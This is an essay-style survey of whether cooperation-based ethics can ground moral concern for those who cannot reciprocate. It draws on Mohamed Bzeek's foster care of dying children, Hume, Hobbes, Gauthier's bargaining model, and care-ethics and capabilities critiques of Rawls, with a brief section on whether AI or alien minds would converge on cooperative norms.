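# Moral concern for beings who cannot reciprocate, and the limits of cooperation-based ethics

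## Who cannot reciprocate, and what cooperation-based ethics claims

Moral concern for beings who cannot reciprocate is the care that people give, or think they owe, to those who can neither repay a kindness nor punish a wrong. The usual examples are dying infants, people with the most severe disabilities, most animals, and people who will live centuries from now. This concern fits poorly with theories that trace morality to the benefits of cooperation. If moral rules exist because people who keep them do better together than apart, it is not obvious why the rules should protect anyone who contributes nothing.

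Mohamed Bzeek, a Libyan-born foster father near Los Angeles, took in children he knew were dying. When the Los Angeles Times (2017) profiled him, he had buried about ten foster children and was caring for a six-year-old girl with a rare brain malformation. She could not see, hear, or use her arms and legs. She had seizures every day and needed feeding and medication tubes for at least 22 hours a day. She had come to him at one month old, and her doctors had run out of treatments by the time she was two. He slept on a couch next to hers so that she was never alone at night.

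Los Angeles County paid Bzeek about $1,700 a month for the girl's care, and the officials who worked with him plainly admired him. But neither the money nor the admiration came from the girl, and other foster parents could have had both. The county monitored some 35,000 children, about 600 of them with the most severe medical needs, and its officials knew of no other foster parent who took in the terminally ill. Payment therefore doesn't explain his choice well, though we can't infer much from such a rare case about how people usually behave. He explained his choice by talking about the girl: "She has feelings. She has a soul. She's a human being."

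### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Reciprocity means returning benefits for benefits and harms for harms. It is direct when the recipient returns the benefit or harm, as when a farmer mends a neighbour's roof and the neighbour helps with the harvest. It is indirect when third parties return it, as when other villagers hear about the repair and help the farmer with the harvest.

Suppose a giver loses *c* by helping and gains *b* if the recipient repays, which happens with probability *w*. Under direct reciprocity, a self-interested giver has a reason to help when *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. If the recipient can never repay, *w* is zero, and no value of *b* is large enough. Indirect reciprocity replaces *w* with the chance that somebody else will learn of the help and reward it, which need not depend on the recipient's abilities. Villagers could honour a man for feeding an orphan just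 as they honour him for feeding a strong young farmhand, or they could think the food wasted. Both are consistent with the arithmetic, and it is much harder to say whether self-interested villagers would settle on honouring him, since they would also lose something by rewarding people.

A being who cannot reciprocate is one who can neither repay help nor punish harm, now or at any time relevant to the case. The inability to punish matters as much as the inability to repay, because villagers still have a reason to treat a neighbour well if he might burn down a barn in retaliation, even if he will never do anyone a favour.

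### Explaining morality and justifying it

Cooperation-based ethics includes any theory that explains or justifies moral rules by what agents gain from cooperating. Explaining a rule is different from justifying it, but writers on the subject often don't keep the two separate.

The explanatory form is a historical claim that humans have moral feelings because cooperation was beneficial. Hutchins's *Morality as Cooperation Part I* (2024) sets out a version in which natural selection shaped human moral systems as a way of ensuring that social groups survived and did well. Like an explanation of why humans walk upright, this claim is factually true or false, and by itself it does not establish what anyone should do.

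In its justifying form, cooperation-based ethics holds that a rule has authority because the people under it would agree to it for the sake of what cooperation brings them. Hutchins's *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (2024) turns to this form, treating a moral code as a contract that agents join voluntarily and may renegotiate to their own advantage. Hutchins also hopes to show that good codes are equilibria, patterns of behaviour where no single agent gains by acting differently.

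Philosophers who justify morality by agreement disagree about what sort of agreement counts. Contractarians, from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, ask which rules self-interested agents would accept for mutual advantage. Contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon ask which rules people can justify to one another as free and equal persons. Contractualism leaves more room for the weak, since a person can be owed a justification without having anything to trade, but contractualists still have to say who counts as a person for this purpose.

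Contractarian ethics depends heavily on the cooperative surplus, which is what agents produce together beyond what they would produce apart. Suppose two fishermen catch 10 fish a day each when they work alone and 26 in total when they work together. The surplus is 6, and each will accept any split that leaves him with more than 10. If they are joined by a man who cannot fish and needs 3 fish a day, the catch is still 26, and feeding him would take half the surplus. Mutual advantage gives the fishermen no reason to feed him, and Gauthier accepted this consequence.

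The fishermen might feed the man anyway because one of them is his brother. His protection would then depend on the brother's feelings and on the brother staying in the crew. Philosophers say a being has moral standing when others owe it consideration for its own sake, and not only because someone else cares about it. In his remark about his foster daughter, Bzeek claimed this standing for her. A contractarian could have protected her too, but only because Bzeek loved her and was able to work and bargain.

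The explanatory and justifying forms can also fail separately. If biologists showed that concern for infants began with parental care and owed nothing to trade between adults, that would count against the explanatory form but not against contractarians, who don't claim to describe the past. If biologists showed that pity evolved entirely because it won allies, it would not follow that pity is a mistake where there are no allies to win. Similarly, people use colour vision to look at paintings, though it may have spread among primates because it helped them find ripe fruit.

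### What each can return, and when

The beings in this debate differ a good deal in what they can give back. People have ordinary self-interested reasons to treat some of them well, but almost none to treat others well.

| Who | What they can return, and when | Self-interested reason to care for them |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | Work, support and retaliation, later | Investment |
| The old | Work and child-rearing, earlier | The young expect to grow old |
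| People with a disability acquired in mid-life | Contributions earlier, and often still | Insurance against a risk all share |
| People with severe lifelong disabilities | Anything from a full working life to a smile | Varies with the person; sometimes none |
| Animals | Milk, labour, company or danger, now | Only what keeps the benefit coming or the danger away |
| Future people | Nothing to anyone now alive | None |

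Most infants do not strictly count as beings who cannot reciprocate, because they grow up. Parents who feed a child may one day depend on an adult who remembers how they behaved. This argument for care as an investment does not apply to a child who will die before growing up. The first of Bzeek's foster children to die, in 1991, was not yet a year old.

The old, by contrast, contributed before they needed care. A purely self-interested agent has no reason to reward that past service unless something connects it to future benefits. For instance, young people may watch how the old are treated and want the same treatment when they grow old.

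The insurance argument is the strongest in the table. Anyone may have a stroke or fall off a ladder tomorrow, so everyone has a reason to contribute now in return for a promise of support. But insurance works because people buy it before they know who will need it, and adults negotiating the terms already know they were not born with a brain malformation. The argument covers lifelong conditions only through the negotiators' worries about children they may yet have, which is a weaker motive for those who want none.

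Animals can benefit humans in many ways, and some can threaten them, but animals cannot agree to keep a rule in return for humans keeping it. A farmer gets milk from a cow whether or not he thinks he owes her anything, as long as he keeps her healthy enough to produce it.

Future people are the extreme case, because the living can greatly affect them and they can do nothing in return. Neighbouring generations overlap and can bargain with each other, but people three centuries apart cannot. Some philosophers describe saving for posterity as a form of reciprocity in which each generation hands on what it received from the one before. This is a loose use of the word, because a generation that looked only to its own advantage would spend its inheritance instead of passing it on.

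Whether someone can reciprocate is a matter of degree and partly a guess, not a fixed property of the person. Bzeek's son Adam, born with brittle bones and dwarfism, was so fragile as a baby that changing his nappy could break a bone. At 19, the Los Angeles Times reported, he weighed about 65 pounds, was studying computer science and drove an electric wheelchair to class. Anyone estimating his future contribution when he was a baby would probably have got it badly wrong. Many disabled people work, raise children, look after others and keep their promises, and how much they can do depends on wheelchairs and accessible buildings as well as on their bodies. People who predict that someone will never give anything back often have a financial interest in that prediction.

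Even the six-year-old girl gave something in return. Her paediatrician said that she cried to be held when she was feeling well, and could make her needs known. In the WOSU radio interview *A Foster Parent For Terminally Ill Children* (2017), Bzeek explained that he reached her through touch and that she smiled when he played with her. If a smile counts as repayment, hardly any human being is wholly unable to reciprocate, but cooperation theories depend on a different kind of return. Her smile did not add to what a group could produce, and she could not have withheld it as a penalty for neglect. Under those theories, a being must be able to give or withhold enough to change a self-interested agent's calculations, and she could not.

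### Origin, justification and other minds

Cases like hers raise three questions. Where does concern for the helpless come from? What, if anything, justifies it? Would other minds, such as aliens or AI systems, have it simply because they too had learned to cooperate? Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, a mind that never had a mother might lack this concern even if the concern began with mammals nursing their young and is entirely justified.

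The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), comes up often on the question about other minds. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would come to use because the structure of the world favours it. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. In a box of gas, chaos wipes out nearly every detail of the particles' initial state, while the total energy, the number of particles and the volume persist. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that very different minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. He presented it as mainly an empirical claim that still needed testing.

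Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Take two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden quantity Λ in some agent's model of them. Λ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the agent knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

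The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Measuring either of two distant chunks of the gas reveals their shared temperature, and once that is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that when one agent's concept meets both conditions, any other agent who makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and whose own concept satisfies mediation, has the information needed to reconstruct it. In the gas example, the second agent's concept must capture everything the two chunks have in common, including their temperature. They also proved that a concept that fails redundancy has no such guarantee.

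The theorem is about concepts that minds use to predict things, and so is the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite, such as babies who learn a word from a handful of examples and neural networks that contain concepts people recognise. Neither bears directly on motives, since a swindler may understand kindness very well without being kind.

Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes a related case that the norms of cooperation could be natural abstractions, without relying on Wentworth's mathematics. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking. Two friends who must meet in Paris, with no time or place fixed, will tend to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines members of every successful civilisation trying in the same way to match one another's answer to the question "is stealing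 good or bad?" It is easy to argue that a norm against stealing helps a civilisation keep its plans and supplies stable, and hard to argue for the opposite norm. Everyone can notice this imbalance and expect the others to notice it, so they converge on "bad". He argues in the same way that they would judge mutually beneficial trade to be good. He claims that very different civilisations could recognise such norms, not that every civilisation would obey them.

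Critch defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem "capable of mutual coordination", and he expressly excludes stable predation and parasitism. By this definition, someone who takes a hen's eggs every morning is not stealing. Critch does list healing among the things that diverse civilisations would call good, and a doctor can heal a patient who will never contribute anything. But his general justification for such norms is that they help civilisations survive and grow, and it is hard to see how that covers Bzeek's foster children.

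Commenters under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* doubted even the part about theft. One pointed out that a civilisation of raiders would condemn theft from its own members and approve of theft from outsiders. Critch replied that theft between groups is just theft at the next level up, where it damages a larger system that could have prospered by trade. That answer is reasonable for outsiders who can trade or fight back, but it doesn't apply to those who can do neither. Another commenter imagined countless agents serving one central intelligence, among whom taking resources without asking merely saves time. These agents might never consider whether stealing is wrong.

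Nate Soares argued in his post *Niceness is unnatural* that human niceness depends on details of human minds. In a comment on the post, Wentworth was fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees or other people, are natural abstractions, but agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole are one. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to qualify than human values as a whole, though he would not have put high confidence on them either. He also granted Soares that the human versions of niceness and cooperation, even if they are natural abstractions, may be so only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. Niceness may be an obvious concept among creatures of similar build and strength who notice kindness and respond to it, but the useful summary of how agents behave might be a different concept among minds that differ enormously in power or do not respond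 to kindness at all. Wentworth thought this should be tested by experiment, and hoped that would happen before AI far surpassed human abilities.

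## Morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, and whom it leaves out

David Hume gave the problem its best-known form in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that its members could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own no property, because people could take whatever they wanted from them without suffering for it.

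Hume reached this conclusion from his view of justice. He held that people have rules of property because the rules are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. Nobody claims to own the air, which is plentiful, and the starving survivors of a shipwreck may take whatever food they find. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that Hume's earlier *Treatise* named two such conditions, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Hume added rough equality of power only in the *Enquiry*.

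Hume thought that animals were plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures. He wrote that Europeans' own superiority had tempted them to imagine Native Americans in that position too, and that they had then treated them without humanity or justice. He thought women usually had enough charm to break up men's alliance against them. Baier thinks that women were his real subject in the passage. She objects that children make no laws and yet can hold rights under the laws that adults make. So she reads Hume charitably, as saying only that the weak cannot count on the rules that the strong make for one another. Whether those rules protect the weak then depends on what reasons the strong have to include them.

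### Hobbes and the power to do harm

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes based the rules of peace largely on fear. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone does better if all give up the liberty to attack. Others gain no safety from such a bargain with someone who poses no threat.

Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, collects Hobbes's scattered remarks about those who cannot reciprocate. Hobbes left it to the sovereign's laws to decide whether a "strange and deformed birth" counts as human. He gave mothers the natural liberty to nourish a newborn or abandon it. He held that animals, like humans, have a natural right to all things, but this right is only a liberty and obliges no one to leave them alone. A sensible Hobbesian ruler would still protect most children, since the state needs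 future citizens. But Eggers finds nothing in Hobbes that would oblige the ruler to protect all of them, and thinks severely disabled children might get no protection.

Contract theories can leave out babies and people in comas because the other parties may gain nothing by agreeing with them. Eggers argues that their inability to sign a contract is not the obstacle, since modern contractarians ask what people would agree to if they had the chance, and anyone can ask that on their behalf. Under the German philosopher Peter Stemmer's power condition, a party can join the bargain only if it can do something that the others want to secure or prevent.

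### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier developed the modern version of this theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he had described moral principles as those rational people would use to choose their actions when cooperating, provided they expected others to do the same. He contrasted this with Rawls's theory, in which the parties choose principles without knowing who they are. Gauthier's bargainers know their own circumstances and capacities.

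Suppose that two people, A and B, can each produce 4 units of food alone, and that together they can produce 12. A third person, C, produces nothing, alone or with others, and needs 1 unit to stay alive. Without any agreement, A, B and C would have 4, 4 and 0 units respectively. This is the baseline, so the cooperative surplus is 12 − 8 = 4 units.

To divide the surplus, Gauthier has each bargainer begin by claiming as much as he could get without driving the others away. A can claim 8, since that still leaves B his 4, and B can claim 8 for the same reason. They can't both have it, so each must concede something. Gauthier measures the concession as a fraction of what the person stood to gain:

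relative concession = (claim − share received) / (claim − baseline)

He argued that rational bargainers would choose the division that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible, a rule he called minimax relative concession. If A took 7 and B took 5, A would concede (8 − 7)/(8 − 4), or a quarter, and B would concede three quarters, so B would have good reason to hold out. At 6 each, both concede a half, and any other division would make one of them concede more than that.

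Gauthier lets a person claim only the surplus that he helps to produce. C's largest claim is therefore 0, the same as his baseline, so he has nothing to concede. A and B have a reason to insist on this limit. If C could claim the surplus as they do, the same rule would give each of the three a third of it, and A and B would do worse than if they had bargained without him.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
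|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B cooperate, and leave C out | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A and B cooperate, and feed C | 5½ | 5½ | 1 |
| C claims the surplus as an equal party | 5⅓ | 5⅓ | 1⅓ |

Unlike a healthy infant or a retired worker, C contributes nothing at any stage of his life, so any share he gets has to come from A or B.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose A robs B of 2 units before they sit down to talk. Their baselines become 6 and 2, the surplus is still 4, and the rule now gives A 8 and B 4. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that the bargaining carries any unfairness at the start through to the outcome. Gauthier dealt with this by adding the Lockean proviso, which says roughly that people may not bring to the table anything they gained by making others worse off. His reason was practical, since victims of robbery don't keep agreements willingly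 and forcing them to takes resources. But that reason doesn't extend to C, because A loses no future partner if he takes C's blanket.

Agreeing on a division is easier than keeping to it. Suppose A and B get 6 each if both keep the agreement and 4 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 7 and leaves the other with 3. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two people who always take their best available option will end up with 4 each. Gauthier replied that a rational person would adopt a disposition to keep agreements with people who seem likely to keep them too, which he called constrained maximization.

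This disposition benefits people only if others can tell, to some extent, who has it. In a simplified version, honest people always recognise one another and see through a cheat with probability *p*. The cheat gets 4 when they see through him and 7 when they don't, for an average of 7 − 3*p*, which is less than the honest person's 6 whenever *p* is above one third. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, notes that Gauthier later revised the idea, replacing constrained maximizers with people who coordinate on outcomes that none could improve on without making someone else worse off. Neither version helps C, because although he may be an excellent judge of character, seeing through a cheat is useful only to someone who can refuse to work with him.

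Gauthier acknowledged this result, and Eggers quotes his statement that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Stemmer drew the same conclusion about animals, seriously disabled people and future generations, and thought children would get only partial protection. Cook reports that where the theory clashes with strong moral convictions, Gauthier thought people should doubt the convictions.

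The result depends on Gauthier's assumption, which he called non-tuism, that bargainers take no interest in the interests of those they deal with. His account of rationality doesn't require this assumption. In his 1983 lecture, he even counted as egoists people with interests directed at others, so long as those interests didn't simply depend on what the others wanted. Eggers suggests that Gauthier and Stemmer left out altruism because they wanted a justification that would work even on people who doubt that altruism exists. If A loves C, the bargain may come out differently.

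### Standing conferred by those who care

If A is C's father, he can feed C out of his own 6 units and keep 5, but this gift does nothing to stop B from hurting C. G. R. Grice suggested in 1967 that contractors who care about children would build protection for them into the agreement itself. Christopher Morris developed a version of the same idea. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, draws on Morris to distinguish primary moral standing, which belongs to those who can agree to mutual restraint, from secondary standing, which contractors confer on beings they care about. Cohen holds that people would owe consideration directly to an infant with secondary standing, not only to its parents. He thinks the same could be true of some animals.

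Whether B would accept such a rule depends on how much A cares about C. A and B each lose 2 units if they stop working together. If C's safety is worth more than 2 units to A, he can credibly refuse to work with anyone who harms C, and B will give way as long as he loses less than 2 by leaving C alone. If A cares less than that, B can ignore the threat.

Stemmer objected that the agreement could reflect only interests that every party shares, and not everybody cares about small children. Eggers answers that two neighbours can trade cherries for pears without wanting the same fruit, and a person who cares about children can likewise offer something to a person who doesn't. He adds that if enough people care, they could agree among themselves and become strong enough to enforce the agreement on the rest. This is a good argument, and it probably covers most children in any society where most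 adults are fond of some child.

Cook raises two objections to conferred standing. First, the contractors have standing because of their own capacities, while C's standing depends on other people's feelings. Second, the contractors must be altruistic enough to accept the losses from refusing to cooperate, so self-interest no longer explains the resulting morality. The second objection seems weaker than the first, since a father's wish to keep his son alive is as much his own interest as his wish for food.

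If morality is a bargain for mutual advantage, a dependent whom nobody loves is the hardest to protect. If he has no parents or friends, none of the bargainers has any reason to speak up for him. Parents might still want a rule that covers all children, since their own could be orphaned, and a general rule is easier to enforce than a list of names. That rule could protect an unloved infant, and perhaps also an unloved disabled child, since any parent might have a disabled child. But the bargainers decide whom the rule covers, and they have no such reason to include an enemy's children or a kind of animal that nobody likes. Cohen accepts this. He suggests that people may owe nothing to Gila monsters, which are venomous lizards, though they might forbid anyone to destroy them needlessly because a compound in their saliva is useful for treating diabetes.

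Shane Courtland tried to justify protecting the weak without relying on anyone's affection for them. As Eggers describes the argument, strong people need partners they can trust and will shun anyone who is vicious to the weak, so it is in their own interest to treat the weak decently too. Courtland cites research linking violence towards animals with violence towards people, and observes that nobody would let a person stay the night after just seeing them torment a cat.

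Eggers replies that people might refuse to have the man in the house and still do business with him. He also points out that all this evidence comes from people who grew up in societies that already condemn cruelty to the weak. In such a society, cruelty marks someone as a rule-breaker. Courtland would have to show that cruelty also predicts cheating among people who have never put moral limits on how they treat the weak, and it is not clear how anyone could.

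### Trust and shared goals

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed a different repair, in which contract theorists would model the making of a society on building trust instead of bargaining. Someone who could never negotiate a share of anything may still trust the people who look after her.

Eggers considers a similar idea in terms of self-interest. Gauthier had denied that humans cooperate with horses. Eggers replies that a horse behaves differently towards people who treat it well, and that its owner treats it well partly for that reason, so the relationship looks much like an agreement. Some goods, such as affection and gratitude, cannot be taken by force, and Bzeek's foster daughter had affection to give him.

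A child's trust gives a selfish person a reason to protect her only if he wants it. Eggers concedes that many people have no use for the affection of someone else's child or pet, and that on this argument they would have no obligation to either. A child in an institution whom nobody visits may be just as capable of trust as a child with devoted parents, and she needs the protection most. A defender of the argument could reply that the capacity for trust is enough, whether or not anyone wants to be trusted. That would protect her, but it abandons the appeal to self-interest, because a selfish person has no reason to respect a capacity that doesn't benefit him. It would also leave out anyone too badly brain-damaged to recognise a carer.

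Cook's own solution is based on shared goals. Adults who plan to paint a house together need to understand a good deal about each other's intentions, more than small children and some disabled people can. But a child and an adult can put away toys together, picking up different toys and waiting their turn at the box, and each comes to rely on the other. Cook argues that this reliance creates duties, provided the goal is decent, and that the ability to share goals is therefore enough for equal standing.

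Cook's account handles the unloved child better than conferred standing does. If her standing rests on her own ability to share goals, she keeps it even when nobody will play with her. It is less clear what anyone would then owe her, because the duties Cook describes arise from sharing that has actually taken place. Cook is a contractualist, so he starts with people already committed to recognising one another as free and equal and doesn't derive her standing from self-interest. Gauthier's A and B, by contrast, would have no reason to share a goal with C.

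Cook's test also excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and many kinds of animals. He calls this appropriate, yet he also claims his account includes everyone for whom we have moral concern. Many people are concerned about animals, and relatives are certainly concerned about family members in a vegetative state. A newborn can't put away toys either, so the youngest of the dying infants Bzeek took in would fail the test unless Cook counted abilities they would never live to develop.

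### Whether the contract is all of morality

A contractarian can accept all of this and still deny that anyone may torture C. A chess club's rules don't cover how to treat non-members, but nobody concludes that members may assault them. Hume took this position when he said the laws of humanity would protect his weak creatures, though justice would not. Scanlon also presents his contract as covering only part of morality.

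The reply answers the crude objection that contractarians must approve of cruelty. But it leaves C's protection entirely to something outside the contract, which needs its own basis. For Hume, this was a sentiment of humanity that most people share. It reaches further than love, since people pity strangers, and could protect a child whom nobody in particular cares about. Yet Hume himself reported that Europeans in America had thrown off humanity along with justice, and he thought the weak would hold their possessions only by permission of the strong. If C's neighbours grew tired of feeding him, he could complain that they were unkind, but not that they had taken anything that was his.

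This reply is harder for Gauthier to use, because he said in his lecture that he believed moral theory as a whole is part of the theory of rational choice. That belief is false if a second part of morality has some other basis. If there is no second part, C has no moral claim on anyone who doesn't care about him.

The case against C is a deduction. If A and B know their own strengths, care only about their own shares and have nothing to gain or fear from C, they will not agree to feed him. The existence of generous people does not refute this, and the deduction is not evidence that real people resemble A and B. Cook remarks that a glance at how we neglect the poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty. But people neglect others for many reasons, including distance and ignorance, and some people do feed those in C's position. Eggers concludes that if the contractors can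 care about others, how far they would protect children or animals depends on how common that care is among large groups of people, which philosophers cannot settle by argument.

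## Care ethics and the capabilities approach against Rawls, and the replies

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the social contract a different purpose from Gauthier's. He thought nobody deserves to be born talented or healthy, so he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who in it they were. Rawls also set aside cases like that of C, the man who can produce nothing, though his approach seems well suited to them. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether his theory can cover such cases.

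### What Rawls's parties know

Rawls called his imaginary choice the original position. Each party represents a citizen, but a "veil of ignorance" hides that citizen's sex, race, religion, talents and social class. Each party tries to get its citizen as many primary goods as it can, meaning things that help people whatever their aims in life: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

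Rawls argued that the parties would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose one society pays its three kinds of worker 2, 10 and 18 units, and another pays them 6, 7 and 8. A gambler might pick the first, which has the higher average. Rawls's parties choose once, for a whole life, and cannot estimate the odds, so he thought they would pick the second, where the worst-paid get 6.

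Behind the veil, the parties still know that every citizen they might represent is a "normal and fully cooperating" member of society "over a complete life". In the earlier example, A and B produce 12 units of food together. Parties who know they represent either A or B would split the food 6 and 6, and C would get nothing from their agreement. If they might also be representing C, they would give each person 4, as long as A and B kept working as hard for a smaller share.

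Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, works out whom this assumption excludes. The words "over a complete life" include healthy children, who will work later, and retired people, who worked earlier. Stark also includes wheelchair users who could work if buildings had ramps. The people excluded are those who could not take part however willing their society was to accommodate them, such as adults with the most severe brain injuries. By the same test, Bzeek's foster daughter is excluded too.

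Rawls wanted to solve a simple case before a hard one. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that the difference principle puts the worst-off person ahead of everyone else, however small the benefit. Some medical procedures barely keep a patient alive and are very expensive, so following the principle might reduce everyone else to poverty. Rawls avoided the problem by assuming that no citizen has such needs.

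Rawls didn't think people could treat those he had set aside however they liked. Stark quotes his statement that "we have a duty towards all human beings however severely handicapped", though she notes that he never said whether it was a duty of justice. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* quotes a passage in which Rawls admitted that his theory might not extend to them, and added: "Perhaps we simply lack the ingenuity to see how the extension may proceed."

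### Kittay on carers

Eva Feder Kittay used to tell her introductory philosophy classes that man is a rational animal. As she recalls in her foreword to Beaudry's *The Disabled Contract* (2021), some student would always ask about people with severe intellectual disabilities, and she would treat the question as naive. By the time she was an assistant professor, she was living with her daughter Sesha, who had such disabilities. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she took up the students' question, using Rawls as her main example of a contract theorist.

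Kittay bases human equality on the fact that everyone is some mother's child. Nobody reaches adulthood unless someone, not necessarily a woman or a parent, feeds and protects them for years. Anyone who treats Kittay's daughter Sesha as worthless also dismisses the work of the people who raised her.

Her other main point is that caring for a dependent makes the carer dependent too, on a partner, an employer or the state. A mother who looks after a severely disabled child all day can't also earn a full wage, and she can't walk out of a negotiation, because the child would go hungry. Rawls's assumption therefore hides the situation of many people who are fully able to cooperate.

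Kittay calls her remedy *doulia*, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby repays nobody, but other people support the mother. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, and Los Angeles County's payments to Bzeek fit the pattern. Kittay also wanted Rawls to count care among the primary goods.

*Doulia* explains what society owes the carer better than what anyone owes the child. If nobody had taken in Bzeek's foster daughter, there would have been no carer to support, so society also needs a reason to want such children cared for. Every adult once received care, but that gives a selfish adult no such reason, because he has already had the benefit. Kittay starts from the moral premise that a dependent's need makes a claim on whoever is in a position to meet it, and she does not derive this premise from self-interest or cooperation.

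### Nussbaum's three unsolved cases

Martha Nussbaum made a broader attack in lectures she later developed into *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Silvers and Stein, in *Disability and the Social Contract*, list the three groups she thought contract theory had left out: people with disabilities, economically underdeveloped nations, and animals.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, traces the problem to what contract theorists believe about why people live together. Rawls adopted Hume's view that justice applies among rough equals who all stand to gain from cooperation. His veil of ignorance stops self-interest from distorting the parties' choices. But Nussbaum argues that self-interest has already determined who the parties are, because a contract for mutual advantage makes sense only between people who can benefit but not dominate one another.

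Rawls imagined a further contract, in which representatives of states agree on rules such as keeping treaties and not starting wars. Nussbaum objects that states are far from equal, citing incomes per person of $34,142 in the United States and $490 in Sierra Leone. Rawls later added a duty to help poor and badly governed societies, which she thought too limited. Poor nations differ from beings who cannot reciprocate, though, since they have labour and minerals to sell. They have a weak bargaining position, which a contract theorist can try to correct by adjusting the starting point.

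Nussbaum's alternative is the capabilities approach, which requires a society to secure a threshold level of real opportunities for each person, whatever that person contributes. Her list of ten capabilities includes life, bodily health, emotional attachment, practical reason, play, and control over one's surroundings. She doesn't list care separately because good care supports nearly everything on the list. It keeps a disabled child healthy, frees her from fear, and helps her make friends. Nussbaum uses the same list for Sesha as for anyone else, even though Sesha may not reach the same level, because a separate list would make it easier to stop removing the obstacles in her way.

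She also denies that people cooperate only for gain, and cites the history of American schools as evidence. In 1892 the Supreme Court of Massachusetts let the Cambridge schools exclude John Watson because his appearance and behaviour disturbed other children, although it admitted that he was neither harmful nor disobedient. In 1972 federal courts ordered schools in Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia to educate mentally disabled children, and the District of Columbia court rejected a shortage of money as an excuse. Congress extended the right to the whole country in 1975.

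This shows that a rich society can take on a large cost for children with little bargaining power. It is weaker evidence about motives. Parents of disabled children were prominent among the campaigners, and parents who vote and sue can win protection for their children even when their neighbours care only about themselves. Many of the children later worked, so the money was partly an investment.

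### Choosing the principles and being covered by them

Kittay and Nussbaum make two charges against Rawls that are easy to mistake for each other: that only contributors choose the principles of justice, and that the principles apply only to contributors. *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007), a review in The Hedgehog Review, lists among Nussbaum's targets the assumption that the people who make the contract are also the subjects of justice. Beaudry likewise complains that contract theorists often confuse the parties to a contract with its beneficiaries.

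The objection about who chooses the principles is weak on its own, since children, as Baier noted, can have rights under laws they had no part in making. C's absence from the original position would not harm him if the parties had a reason to make the agreement cover him.

Each of Rawls's parties looks after the citizen he represents and takes no interest in anyone else, so a person without a representative gets nothing. Beaudry traces this exclusion to Kant, who thought that only those able to make the moral law for themselves command respect in their own right. To help someone without a representative, a defender of Rawls has to find him one or give the existing representatives a reason to care about him.

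### Letting the parties imagine severe disability

The obvious way to give C a representative is to let the veil of ignorance hide disability too. The political theorist Brian Barry thought it bizarre that a theory built on undeserved misfortune had special trouble with illness. Wong, in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, argues that it would be irrational for Rawls's parties to exclude the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities. Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, addresses the apparent obstacle of reciprocity, arguing that this ideal was central to Rawls's thought in the 1950s but is not an independently essential part of his mature theory.

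Stark takes reciprocity more seriously. She argues that if the parties might represent C, they would still choose the difference principle, and C would have the same claim as A and B to everything A and B produced. The principle would then ignore both the work A and B did and any unusual needs. If C needed 5 units to pay for a nurse, an equal share of 4 would be too little, and if he needed only 1, it would be hard to explain to A and B why he should have 4. Stark thinks that both work and need give people legitimate claims, and she wants a theory that can distinguish the two kinds of claim.

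Stark's solution relies on Rawls's idea that people settle the principles of justice first and write a constitution afterwards. She keeps his assumption at the first stage, so that the difference principle governs only those who work, and drops it at the second. The imaginary delegates who write the constitution must allow that they may be severely disabled, so they guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter, clothing and transport, set as high as the difference principle permits. Some delegates will turn out to have represented people who cannot understand reasons at all. Stark treats these delegates as trustees, an idea she credits to Christie Hartley.

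Read strictly, "as high as the difference principle permits" leaves nothing for C. The principle makes the worst-off worker's prospects as good as possible, and any tax that raises money for C could have raised money for that worker instead. Feeding C 1 unit leaves A and B with 5½ each instead of 6, which makes the worst-off worker poorer. Stark seems to have a looser limit in mind, which rules out only taxes heavy enough to damage the economy. But then something other than the difference principle has to determine how much the workers give up.

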